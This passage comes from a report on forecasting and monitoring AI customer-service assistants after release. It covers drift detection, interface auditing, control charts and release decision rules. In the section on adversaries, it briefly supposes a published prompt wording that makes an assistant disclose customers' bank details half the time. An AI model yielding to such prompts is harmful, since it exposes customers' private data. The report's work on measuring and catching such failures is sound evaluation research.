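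The invented customers wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation instead of 19, and six messages instead of three. Bank staff who read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, correctly identified 77 as real or simulated. A replay avoids this problem because real people wrote its messages. For the hypothetical company, replay is therefore better for estimating a failure rate, while invented customers are more useful for finding problems that develop over several turns.

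Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to decide which versions to test in a live trial, and do not claim to predict exact rates. In one case, they compared 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose the open model Qwen3.5-122B. In simulation, it had failed to look up necessary information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use, and the team revised the new model's prompt before the trial. With real customers, the share of sessions that ended without a request for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

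The improvement is good evidence for that model, but weaker evidence for the simulation used to select it. Nubank gave live trials to the versions that did well in the simulation, so there is no record of how the rejected ones would have done with real customers. A few live trials of rejected versions would show whether the simulation had led Nubank to reject good models, though at some risk to the customers involved. Other developers have less evidence. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar simulator for customer-service agents and lists user behaviour, conversation length, tool use and types of failure as points on which the simulator still needs comparison with real conversations.

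## Detecting change after release

A forecast assumes that the population of outputs it describes stays the same. That population depends on the inputs, the model version, the settings, the system prompt, the tools and the grader, and any of these can change after release. What changed determines which old test results are still valid.

### A new mix of questions

If customers ask about different things but the model answers each kind of question as well as before, the success rates by category remain valid and only their weights in the forecast need updating. Suppose technical questions rise from 50% to 60% of conversations and billing questions fall from 20% to 10%. If the test success rates were 77.5% for technical questions and 95% for billing questions, the overall forecast falls from 84.75% to 83%. The company can detect this shift by sorting conversations by topic, without marking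 any answers. Questions about a newly launched product that the test didn't cover would need their own test.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

When a supplier updates a model, or a company edits the system prompt, the 90.0% no longer describes what customers get, because it was measured on a system that is no longer in use. The company can reuse the questions and the marking guide, but not the old answers. Such changes can also be unauthorised. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

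The software and hardware that run a model can also change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

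A configuration error on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A change released the same day exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable next token. Anthropic does not say what share of requests these two faults affected.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

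A test of the average success rate probably would not have found the routing fault early. If misrouted requests succeeded 45% of the time instead of 85%, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by only 0.3 points. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall by 6.4 points, but only for that hour. Some users were also affected more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The customer-service company could do something similar by sending some of its test questions through the live service every day.

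In 2026 Anthropic published a comparable account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about changes to the product around the model. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic had found no harm from this instruction in weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic each change affected.

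InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who does not work for Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. Her findings largely matched the symptoms that Anthropic later explained, though its account does not confirm all of her claims. The customer-service company's test could miss a fault like the idle-session bug no matter how many questions it contained, because none of its conversations resumes after an hour's pause.

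### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure such changes from outside, shows how a narrow test can mislead. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from composites. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the June version called almost everything composite. They concluded that the model's default guess had changed, which is a change in behaviour but not necessarily a loss of ability.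 They made a similar objection to the study's coding test, which counted a program as a failure if the model had put formatting marks around it that kept it from running directly.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. On the expanded test, the March version of GPT-4 scored 84% and the June version scored 51%, which is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Accuracy with that prompt had therefore fallen, but by much less than in the first results. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less inclined to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. For a company that keeps its prompt fixed, a change in behaviour does as much damage as a lost ability, but it may be easier to repair.

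### Testing whether an interface serves the stated model

A company that rents its model can also test for a change in the replies themselves, without deciding which ones are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from a commercial interface with replies from a reference, which could be the published model file or the same interface a month earlier. For a given prompt, their measure is

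D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

averaged over prompts. Here y and y′ are replies from the reference, z and z′ are replies from the interface, and k measures how many positions in two replies hold the same character or token. If both sources have the same distribution of replies, D is zero, because replies match across the sources as often as they do within each one. To judge whether an observed D could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

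With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that the researchers had altered by quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money) or by watermarking. They then tested 31 interfaces from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's interfaces failed the test, while all of Together AI's passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this and state that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

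Different replies aren't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two interfaces explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. An alarm from this test is therefore a reason to rerun the 1,000 questions, which measure success directly. Benchmark scores alone, however, can miss a change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that they are a poor way to detect a quantized substitute, because the substitute's scores can be close to the original model's.

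Later audits cost less or cover more of the market. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs one reply per prompt and uses natural-looking requests, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to give the auditor special treatment. *KBF* (2026) also examines partial routing, in which only some requests go to a substitute model. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare averages over several. On small open models, this could detect a single step of additional training. They estimate that checking one interface every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the interfaces they could reach through the gateway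 OpenRouter return the probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces from ten providers for over four months. They estimated that Fireworks made about 2.2 changes per interface per year and Chutes about 0.8. These counts include changes to hardware and software, which may make no difference to customers.

Resellers are a greater risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services that resold access to leading models. They checked the model's identity on 24 interfaces from three of these services, and 11 failed. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface but about 37% through the resellers. They warn that a service that passes the check once may still switch models later.

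### Users who respond to the model

The mix of questions can also change because of the model itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use that name for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write the expected loss of a model with parameters θ as

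PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

ℓ is the loss on a case Z. In the ordinary formula for expected error, the distribution of cases is fixed, but here D(θ) depends on which model is in use. The researchers call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the distribution that it produces itself. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if the distribution responds weakly enough to the model and the loss function has certain mathematical properties. Language models don't generally have those properties, so the concept is more useful here than the theorem.

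Suppose the candidate always succeeds on 80% of questions and has an even chance on the rest, for a test score of 90%. After release, each customer whose conversation fails tries once more. Out of 1,000 first attempts, 100 fail, and 50 of the retries succeed. The assistant has then handled 1,100 conversations and succeeded in 950, or 86.4%. The success rate is lower because the retries added hard questions to the traffic, not because the model became worse. Conversations from the previous model's customers would not show this mix exactly, because they would contain retries of the questions that model failed on.

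Other changes in customers' behavior take longer to appear. Customers may learn which wording works, or start to bring problems that they used to take to staff. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on interactive systems which found it difficult to separate how the system adapted to users from how users adapted to the system. Such changes make the old estimates of how common each kind of question is invalid, although the success rate on each old question remains valid as long as the model stays the same. More testing before release can't measure the new mix of questions, because it doesn't exist until the model is in use.

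### Adversaries and new permissions

An attacker looks for the inputs that work best, so average failure rates stop being useful. The company estimated about four disclosures of personal details a month by assuming that users would ask for them in one conversation in 10,000. Suppose someone publishes a wording that works half the time, and such requests rise to one in 1,000 conversations. The company should then expect 500 disclosures a month. That exceeds the clean test's upper bound of 300 serious failures, which applied only to the old traffic. A successful attack remains evidence that the model can fail in this way, at least until someone changes the model or its filters. Blocking the attack may affect other answers, so the company would need to test the repaired system too.

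A new tool or permission changes what can go wrong. If the assistant could only explain the refund policy during the test, it had no chance to issue a wrong refund, so the 10,000 clean conversations can't bound how often it will. The company needs to test refunds in an isolated copy of its systems. It should also retest questions unrelated to refunds, because adding a tool usually means adding its description to the model's instructions, which can affect every answer. The old results provide a baseline for the retest.

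### Monitoring a random sample

Many changes happen without notice, so the company also has to measure the success rate in use. Each week it draws a random sample of real conversations, gives them to the same grader with the same marking guide, and compares the success rate with the forecast. Customer ratings can't replace this sample, because the people who respond may be mostly the unhappy ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants raised this problem in workshops NIST held in 2025.

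Suppose the forecast is 85% and the company labels 400 conversations a week. If nothing has changed, the standard error of a week's result is √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or 1.8 percentage points. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the result is more than 1.96 standard errors from the forecast, so a result below 81.5% raises one. If the true rate has fallen to 80%, the standard error is 2.0 points and the chance of an alarm in a given week is about 77%. If the true rate has fallen only to 83%, the chance is about 21%, and the company would need to label about 2,600 conversations a week to raise that chance to 80%.

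An alarm can also mean the forecast was wrong from the start. If the true rate has been 83% since the day of release, the weekly results will keep falling short of 85% even though nothing has changed. To tell the two problems apart, the company can compare the first four weeks with the forecast, then compare each later week with those four. The second comparison has a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of 1.8, because the 1,600 conversations in the first four weeks are themselves a sample.

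The next step after an alarm is to compare success rates within categories. If the sample's overall rate has fallen to 83% but each category has kept its old rate, a change in the mix of questions explains the fall. If the rate for technical questions has dropped from 77.5% to 70% while the others are steady, the model or a tool it uses for those questions is the more likely cause. A week's sample includes only about 200 technical questions, so the company may need several weeks of data, or extra labels for that category, to tell which explanation is right.

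### Control charts and sequential tests

A weekly test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the company should expect two or three. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots each result against limits that are usually set three standard errors from the expected value. For the assistant, the lower limit is 79.6%. The chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.27% a week, or 13% a year. But the chart is slow to detect small declines, because it compares each week's result with the limits separately instead of combining evidence across weeks.

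A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls from week to week. With p̂ₜ as the success rate in week t, in percent, one suitable version for the assistant is

Cₜ = max( 0, Cₜ₋₁ + 85 − p̂ₜ − 0.9 ),

starting from zero, with an alarm when C exceeds 7.1. The allowance of 0.9 points is half a standard error and keeps ordinary variation from building up. If the success rate falls to 83%, the sum grows by about 1.1 points a week and reaches the limit in about seven weeks. The table compares the three rules, using normal approximations and assuming that each week is independent.

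| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average weeks to detect a fall to 80% | Average weeks to detect a fall to 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test every week | 93% | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Control chart with three-standard-error limits | 13% | 2.3 | 27 |
| CUSUM | 14% | 2.4 | 7 |

The CUSUM is probably the best choice for slow declines. An ordinary chart is easier to explain and catches large failures about as quickly.

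A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company looks at the data. One version compares how likely the results would be if the success rate were 80% and if it were 85%. It starts at 1, multiplies by 0.80/0.85 after each success and by 0.20/0.15 after each failure, and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the true rate stays at 85%, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. A week with 80 failures in 400 conversations would raise the product from 1 to about 37, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

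A sequential test is slow to detect a fall that comes after a long quiet period. A week with exactly 60 failures multiplies the number by about 0.035, so after ten such weeks it is tiny. A fall to 80% would then take about ten more weeks to trigger an alarm. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum never drops below zero, but it can't guarantee a 5% limit over the assistant's lifetime. A sequential test therefore suits a trial with a definite start, and a CUSUM suits monitoring with no planned end.

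All these limits assume that the true rate is constant when nothing is wrong. In OpenAI's data, typical failure rates varied from week to week within one deployment. If the assistant's true rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the yearly chance of a false alarm on the ordinary control chart rises from 13% to about 37%. After a few months, the company can estimate this variation from its own records and widen the limits.

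### What monitoring misses

A weekly sample of 400 conversations is too small to detect rare failures reliably. If one conversation in 10,000 reveals someone's bank details, each week's sample has a 4% chance of containing a case, even though the failure affects about 100 customers a month. To find such failures, the company has to search all its traffic automatically and investigate complaints, but neither method gives a failure rate by itself.

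Some harms don't show up in the conversation. A customer who receives a confident but wrong answer about a warranty may thank the assistant and discover the mistake a year later. A grader who sees only the transcript might count this as a success, unless the marking guide requires checking the answer against the warranty terms. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for data from real use are often late, expensive or unavailable, and that some effects appear only over long periods. The company could follow up a small random sample of cases after several months, but this would not give early warning.

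The sample also leaves out traffic that the company can't or won't read. If customers who opt out of review account for 10% of conversations, and the success rate among the rest is 85%, the overall rate could be from 76.5% to 86.5%. Privacy rules may justify the exclusion, but the company should report how much traffic it excludes and whether that share is growing.

The grader can change too, especially if it is a language model that its supplier updates. Suppose the true success rate is 77.5% and the grader passes all the good answers and a third of the bad ones, so the measured rate is 85%. If an update makes the grader pass half of the bad answers while the true rate falls to 70%, the measured rate stays at 85% even though the company has 75,000 more failures a month. To detect this, the company can keep a fixed set of conversations labeled by human reviewers and have the grader mark them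 again every week. The grader shouldn't be able to tell them from new ones. The set also needs occasional additions, since it can't show how the grader handles new kinds of answers.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that complaints and official incident reports often can't support comparisons between systems. Companies may be tempted to use them in place of a labelled sample because they already collect them. The paper's main example is self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often their test vehicles left automated mode, but the companies drove in different places and conditions, so a lower rate didn't necessarily mean that a car was safer. US crash reports have no matching count of miles driven, and one crash can appear in several reports. Counts also change when the reporting rules change.

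The same problems would affect the assistant. If traffic doubles, complaints may double without any change in quality, and a more prominent complaint button could raise them further. Dividing by the number of conversations would correct for traffic but not for the button. Lin and colleagues present no new data and accept that incident reports are valuable for finding failures. They also point out that a company can't always recover information about exposure later, so it should decide before release what to record. For the assistant, this includes the model version, system prompt and tools behind each conversation. Without these records, the company couldn't trace a decline to a particular update.

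### When to evaluate again

There is no agreed standard for when to repeat an evaluation, and Rao and colleagues list which events should trigger one as an open question. The definition of the output population suggests that if a change might make the system answer an old test question differently, the company should run the test again before the change reaches customers. If only the questions customers ask have changed, the company can reweight the old results and test whatever they don't cover.

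| Change | Evaluation required |
|---|---|
| Different shares of familiar questions | Reweight the old results, then check them against the weekly sample |
| A new kind of question | Test that kind and add it to the forecast |
| New model version | Repeat the full evaluation, including the tests for serious failures |
| Edited system prompt, settings or search tool | Repeat the 1,000 questions as a paired comparison, plus the safety tests that the edit could affect |
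| New hardware or serving software | Test whether the replies have changed, then repeat the 1,000 questions through the live service if they have |
| A new tool or permission | Repeat the full evaluation and add tests of the new action, including attacks |
| A newly discovered attack | Test that attack and variations of it, then repeat the ordinary tests after any repair |
| A new grader or marking guide | Mark a common set of old conversations both ways before comparing results |
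| An alarm that the mix of questions doesn't explain | Repeat the 1,000 questions and look for an unannounced change |

Small edits are the hardest to judge because a full evaluation of every new sentence in a prompt would be slow. But Anthropic's instruction to shorten Claude Code's replies was also a small edit, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt. For the assistant, a paired run of the 1,000 questions with four answers each would usually detect a loss of about 2 points. Each run should again use the originally approved version of the assistant as the fixed reference.

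## Deciding whether the evidence justifies release

The company needs more than an estimate of 84.75% to decide whether to release the candidate. It also needs a threshold for accepting a model, some idea of how bad a wrong release and a wrong rejection would each be, and a list of the actions it could take. It should write these down before it sees the results, because anyone who chooses a threshold afterwards can set it just below the score.

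### An acceptance rule for the assistant

Suppose the company will release the candidate only if it succeeds in at least 85% of real conversations and fails seriously in at most 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can call a condition supported if the whole interval for the rate lies on the acceptable side of the threshold, defeated if the whole interval lies on the other side, and unresolved if the threshold falls inside the interval.

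The benchmark interval of 88.6% to 91.4% is above the required 85%, but it applies to the test's mix of questions. Reweighted to the customers' mix, the estimate is 84.75%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82.5% to 87.0%, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model meets the success condition. It also doesn't settle the condition on serious failures, because 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without one.

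A rule that requires 30,000 conversations without a failure will sometimes reject a very good model. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations is ten times safer than the rule requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the test. If the company plans from the start to run 47,500 conversations and allow one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, and this model passes 92% of the time. Extending the test only after a failure would give a bad model a second chance to pass.

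The candidate must meet both conditions, so one bad result is enough to reject it. Practitioners seem to use benchmarks in much the same way. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work in 2024 and found that a high score did not guarantee deployment, though a low score could prevent it.

### What each mistake would cost

The harm from withholding the candidate depends on how good the current model is. Suppose the current model's success rate is 83%, based on weekly monitoring. If the candidate's true rate is 84.75%, rejecting it for missing the 85% threshold would result in 17,500 more failures a month than releasing it. A fixed threshold makes more sense when the company has an alternative that meets it, such as sending every question to staff.

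A simple calculation brings in the costs. Let p be the probability that the candidate violates the rule, C_R the cost of releasing a model that violates it, and C_W the cost of withholding one that meets it. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

p × C_R < (1 − p) × C_W, or equivalently p < C_W / (C_R + C_W).

If the company had no strong expectation before the test, the reweighted estimate gives a probability of about 59% that the true success rate is below 85%. On that condition alone, the company should release the model only if a wrong rejection would be at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong release. For serious failures, a wrong release is likely to be much worse than a wrong rejection. Requiring a 95% probability that a model meets the rule amounts to treating a wrong release as 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That may be appropriate for the disclosure of bank details, but it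 would be excessive for mistakes about opening hours.

The formula gives every violation the same weight, but a success rate of 84.9% is hardly worse for customers than one of 85.1%, a difference of 2,000 conversations a month. When the true rate is close to the threshold, a wrong decision does little harm, so extensive testing to find out which side the rate is on is seldom worthwhile.

### Releasing, restricting, testing and staging

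The company has options besides accepting or rejecting the candidate. The table compares four actions under the pessimistic assumption that the candidate fails seriously in 3 out of 10,000 conversations of each kind.

| Action | Serious failures by the candidate in the first month | What the company would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all customers | 300 | Both rates, at the customers' expense |
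| Release for billing and account questions only | 150 | Both rates for those questions |
| Run 20,000 more test conversations | 0 | The rate of serious failures, if the tests resemble real use |
| Release to 3% of customers for a month | 9 | Both rates in real use, less precisely than with a full release |

Restricting the candidate to billing and account questions would raise its expected success rate to 92%, with a margin of 1.7 points, which clears the 85% threshold. But it would weaken the evidence about serious failures, because only test conversations on those subjects would count. If they made up half of the 10,000, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures would double to 6 in 10,000. Account questions may also be the most likely to end in a disclosure, so the company might prevent more harm by keeping those from the candidate and letting it answer technical questions. Any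 restriction works only if software sorts the questions correctly.

Further testing puts no customer at risk, and another 20,000 conversations without a serious failure could help show that the candidate meets the condition on such failures. More benchmark questions probably wouldn't settle whether it meets the success condition. If the true success rate is 84.75%, the evaluator would need about 41,000 questions in the customers' mix, with four answers each, to reduce the margin of error to a quarter of a percentage point. The difference at stake is 2,500 conversations a month, and if the candidate is better than the current model, each month of testing delays that improvement for customers.

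In a staged release, the company first gives the candidate to a small share of customers. If it chooses 3% of customers at random, it will have about 30,000 real conversations after a month. If graders who can catch serious failures find none in these conversations, that is evidence that the candidate meets the condition, even if tests don't resemble real use. The company could also grade 5,000 of the conversations for ordinary success, which would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, or somewhat more if the same customers write repeatedly. It could also compare the candidate directly with the current model over the same weeks.

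In a staged release, the failures affect real customers. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the month would bring about nine serious failures. The candidate would handle about 1,000 conversations a day, and the first failure would come after about 3,300 on average, so a rule to stop at the first failure would usually end the trial within days. But if staff took a week to notice that failure, about two more customers would be affected. Staging therefore limits harm only from failures that the company can detect quickly, and it cannot quickly detect mistakes such as wrong warranty advice.

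The first users in a staged release are often not a random sample of all users. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers in the following days. It reserved the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Restricting access this way limits who can misuse the model, but people chosen for being trustworthy reveal little about how often others will misuse it. OpenAI also set up an alignment evaluation that could block Astra's use inside the company, so its employees were in effect the first stage of the release.

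### When evidence determines an action

Two models could each score 90.0% and get through 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure, even if one fails seriously once in a million conversations and the other once in 5,000. The company's rule would allow the release of the first but not the second, so this evidence isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this kind of example into a general test. They write the evidence about a candidate s as E(s) and the right action as D(s). A benchmark is complete for a decision if all candidates with the same evidence require the same action, which means that there is a function φ with

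D(s) = φ(E(s)).

If the members of a group share the same evidence but require different actions, the group is "mixed" and the benchmark is incomplete. Calculating another statistic from the same evidence can't help, because every member would get the same value. The evaluator has to measure something else on which the members differ.

In simulations, Mansouri and Arai separate measurement error from what a benchmark leaves out. The error in predicting the quantity that matters is at most

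δ + Rg,

where δ is the error on the quantity that the benchmark measures, g is the size of the part that it doesn't register, and R is how far candidates can vary in that part. More test questions reduce only δ. Intervals designed for 95% coverage contained the measured quantity 94.98% of the time, but an unmeasured one only 10.07% of the time. Even with δ at zero, the evidence determined the action for only 45.4% of candidates when g was at its largest.

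The real data in the paper come from toxicology, materials science and small image classifiers, not language models. In the toxicology data, seven laboratory tests of a compound served as the benchmark, and the decision to predict was the result of another test. The mixed share was 97.9%, but a single exception makes a large group mixed, and choosing the majority answer in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. That low error rate is a little misleading, because one answer was far more common than the other. The seven tests removed only about 15% of the errors made by always giving the common answer.

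In one set of materials data, predictions of one property led to the wrong decision about another for 20.3% of materials. Mansouri and Arai reduced this to 0.128% by deciding at once only where past cases with similar evidence all agreed, and measuring the second property directly everywhere else. They could decide only 2.46% of cases at once, so almost all of the improvement came from direct measurement. They also calculate when the extra measurements are worth their cost:

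cost of one measurement < cost of one wrong decision × (wrong decisions avoided / measurements made).

The break-even point was 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision for the materials and 1.18% for the compounds. The company could use the same formula to decide which replies staff should check before customers see them. A check that caught every mistake would prevent 22.5 wrong answers per 100 technical questions but only 5 per 100 billing questions. Checking a reply is therefore worthwhile if it costs no more than 22.5% of the cost of a wrong answer for technical questions, or 5% for billing questions.

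The strict definition is too demanding for language models, since no finite sample of a model's answers completely rules out a bad failure rate. Under the paper's more tolerant version, the evidence is good enough if a single action is never more than ε worse than the best one, for any candidate that fits the evidence. Releasing the assistant's candidate could lower the success rate from 83% to 82.5%, which is 5,000 extra failures a month. Withholding it could mean missing a rise to 87%, which would avoid 40,000. If the company tolerates 10,000 extra failures a month, its evidence about ordinary success is good enough for release, even though the 85% condition is unresolved. Serious failures could still change the decision, because the candidate could add up to 290 a month if the current model has ten.

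### Findings that do not join up

By this point the company may have a benchmark score, 10,000 clean tests, a replay of past conversations and a study of how many wrong refunds its staff catch. Reynolds describes two ways that chaining these together to forecast what will happen to customers can fail, even when the evidence for each step is good.

The studies may have measured different things, so their findings can all be true even if the application's final output is unreliable. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that does its own searches. Neither study measured how often the application misses an important case. If that happens on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos would be defective.

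Chains can also fail when the studies match perfectly. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after review. Predicting Z from B requires

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible values d of D. A study of review that pools all systems estimates P(Z | D), which leaves out B. To see the effect, suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying 90% to both systems predicts that one defective memo will remain from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one. If reviewers in fact caught 39 of the low-scoring system's obvious mistakes but only six of the other's subtle ones, the true numbers are the reverse.

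Reynolds applies the argument to an imaginary employment-law practice in Ontario, with invented results. The firm wants an application to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer will check each memo line by line. The developer reports a high score in legal reasoning for the underlying model, but the firm runs its own test on 200 past requests of each kind, and repeats each request with irrelevant cases added to the search results. For each kind of request and each search condition, the firm requires that the 95% upper bound on the rate of defects remaining after review be below 3%, and that no memo cite a source that can't be found.

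| Request and search results | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective after review (of 200) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary results | 38 | 1 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary results | 52 | 18 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Defeated |

With ordinary search results, review removed 97% of the defects in memos on termination clauses but only 65% of those in memos on notice. Anyone who measured review on termination memos and applied the result to notice memos would have badly underestimated the remaining defects. The study therefore justifies using the application only for termination clauses, with the same software and review. It also doesn't confirm that the benchmark score predicts defects. The firm tested only one application, so the score was the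 same for every request and can't explain which memos were defective.

The firm's rule is severe for a sample of 200. Two defects give an upper bound of 3.11%, which exceeds the 3% limit, so the sample passes only with zero or one. A workflow with a true defect rate of 1%, a third of what the firm tolerates, would pass this part of the rule only about 40% of the time. Reynolds acknowledges that the exact bounds are conservative, and leaves the 3% limit and the ban on untraceable citations to the firm, as judgements about consequences. Before authorizing the application, even with supported results, the firm still has to compare reviewed drafting with alternatives, such as search suggestions only or no assistant, on errors, lawyers' time and confidentiality.

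### Model-level evidence and forecasts of output rates

In a position paper, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue more broadly that tests of the model alone cannot establish how well aligned a deployed system is. They distinguish four levels of evidence: the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, and its deployment in an organisation. They hold that a claim about one level needs evidence from that level.

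The evidence for this is an audit of 16 alignment benchmarks, in which pairs of trained coders recorded what each one scores. None of the 16 scored whether a model's output helps the user check it. Of the 11 in the main group, only τ-bench, a customer-service test, got even partial credit for measuring users' control over how a model reaches its answer. The audit didn't test how well the benchmarks' scores predict behaviour in real products.

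OpenAI's replay study forecast failure rates in ChatGPT with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Its replays used real users' conversations and imitated the product's software, so they included much of the information that Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues say is missing from ordinary benchmarks. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore doesn't contradict their position, and the largest errors support it, because they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. The study shows that evaluators who reproduce enough of the deployment can predict some output rates before release, at least to within a small factor and for failures that a grader can recognise.

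Model-level tests have some predictive value, and the position would go too far if it denied this. The example of two medical assistants built on one model shows that such products can differ, but not how much they usually do. If the company replaces only the model and keeps its prompt, tools and customers, there is less uncertainty than with a new product, and a clearly worse benchmark result would be a good reason for caution. The company can find out how far a benchmark gain carries over by testing the complete product.

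### From failed outputs to harm

A forecast of output rates still leaves open how much harm the failures will do. For N conversations a month, a rough calculation adds up the expected harm from each kind of failure k:

H = Σ N × eₖ × rₖ × (1 − cₖ) × hₖ.

Here eₖ is exposure, the share of conversations in which the failure could happen, and rₖ is the rate of failure in those conversations. cₖ is the share of failures that a filter, a staff member or the customer catches in time, and hₖ is the average harm from a failure that none of these catches in time.

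Suppose 20,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations concern account access, and the candidate discloses someone's details in 5 out of every 1,000 of them. That makes 100 disclosures, exactly the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. If a filter stops 80% of them and each of the rest does $5,000 of damage, the monthly harm is $100,000. The candidate also gives 152,500 ordinary wrong answers. If someone catches 40% of them in time and each of the others costs a customer $1, they do $91,500 of harm. Ordinary wrong answers are more than 1,500 times as common as disclosures but do about the same damage, so a better filter could easily be worth more than an improvement in the ordinary success rate.

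Multiplying averages in this way can repeat the mistake in Reynolds's second kind of broken chain. The total is right only if mild and severe failures of the same kind are equally easy to catch. If reviewers catch small refund errors but approve large ones that look plausible, the harm will exceed the estimate. The company can reduce this problem by grouping refund errors by size and measuring how often reviewers catch the errors in each group. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as the loss of privacy, and a company may reasonably set a limit on disclosures that applies regardless of gains elsewhere.

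Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure benefits to people as well as the quality of outputs. They define a system's utility as

U = C_after − C_before,

where C is a list of measures of what a person can do in pursuit of a goal. The "before" can also be the same person working without the system at the same time. For the assistant, C might include whether customers got the refund they were owed and how long it took. A drop in wrong answers would then count only as far as it improved those results.

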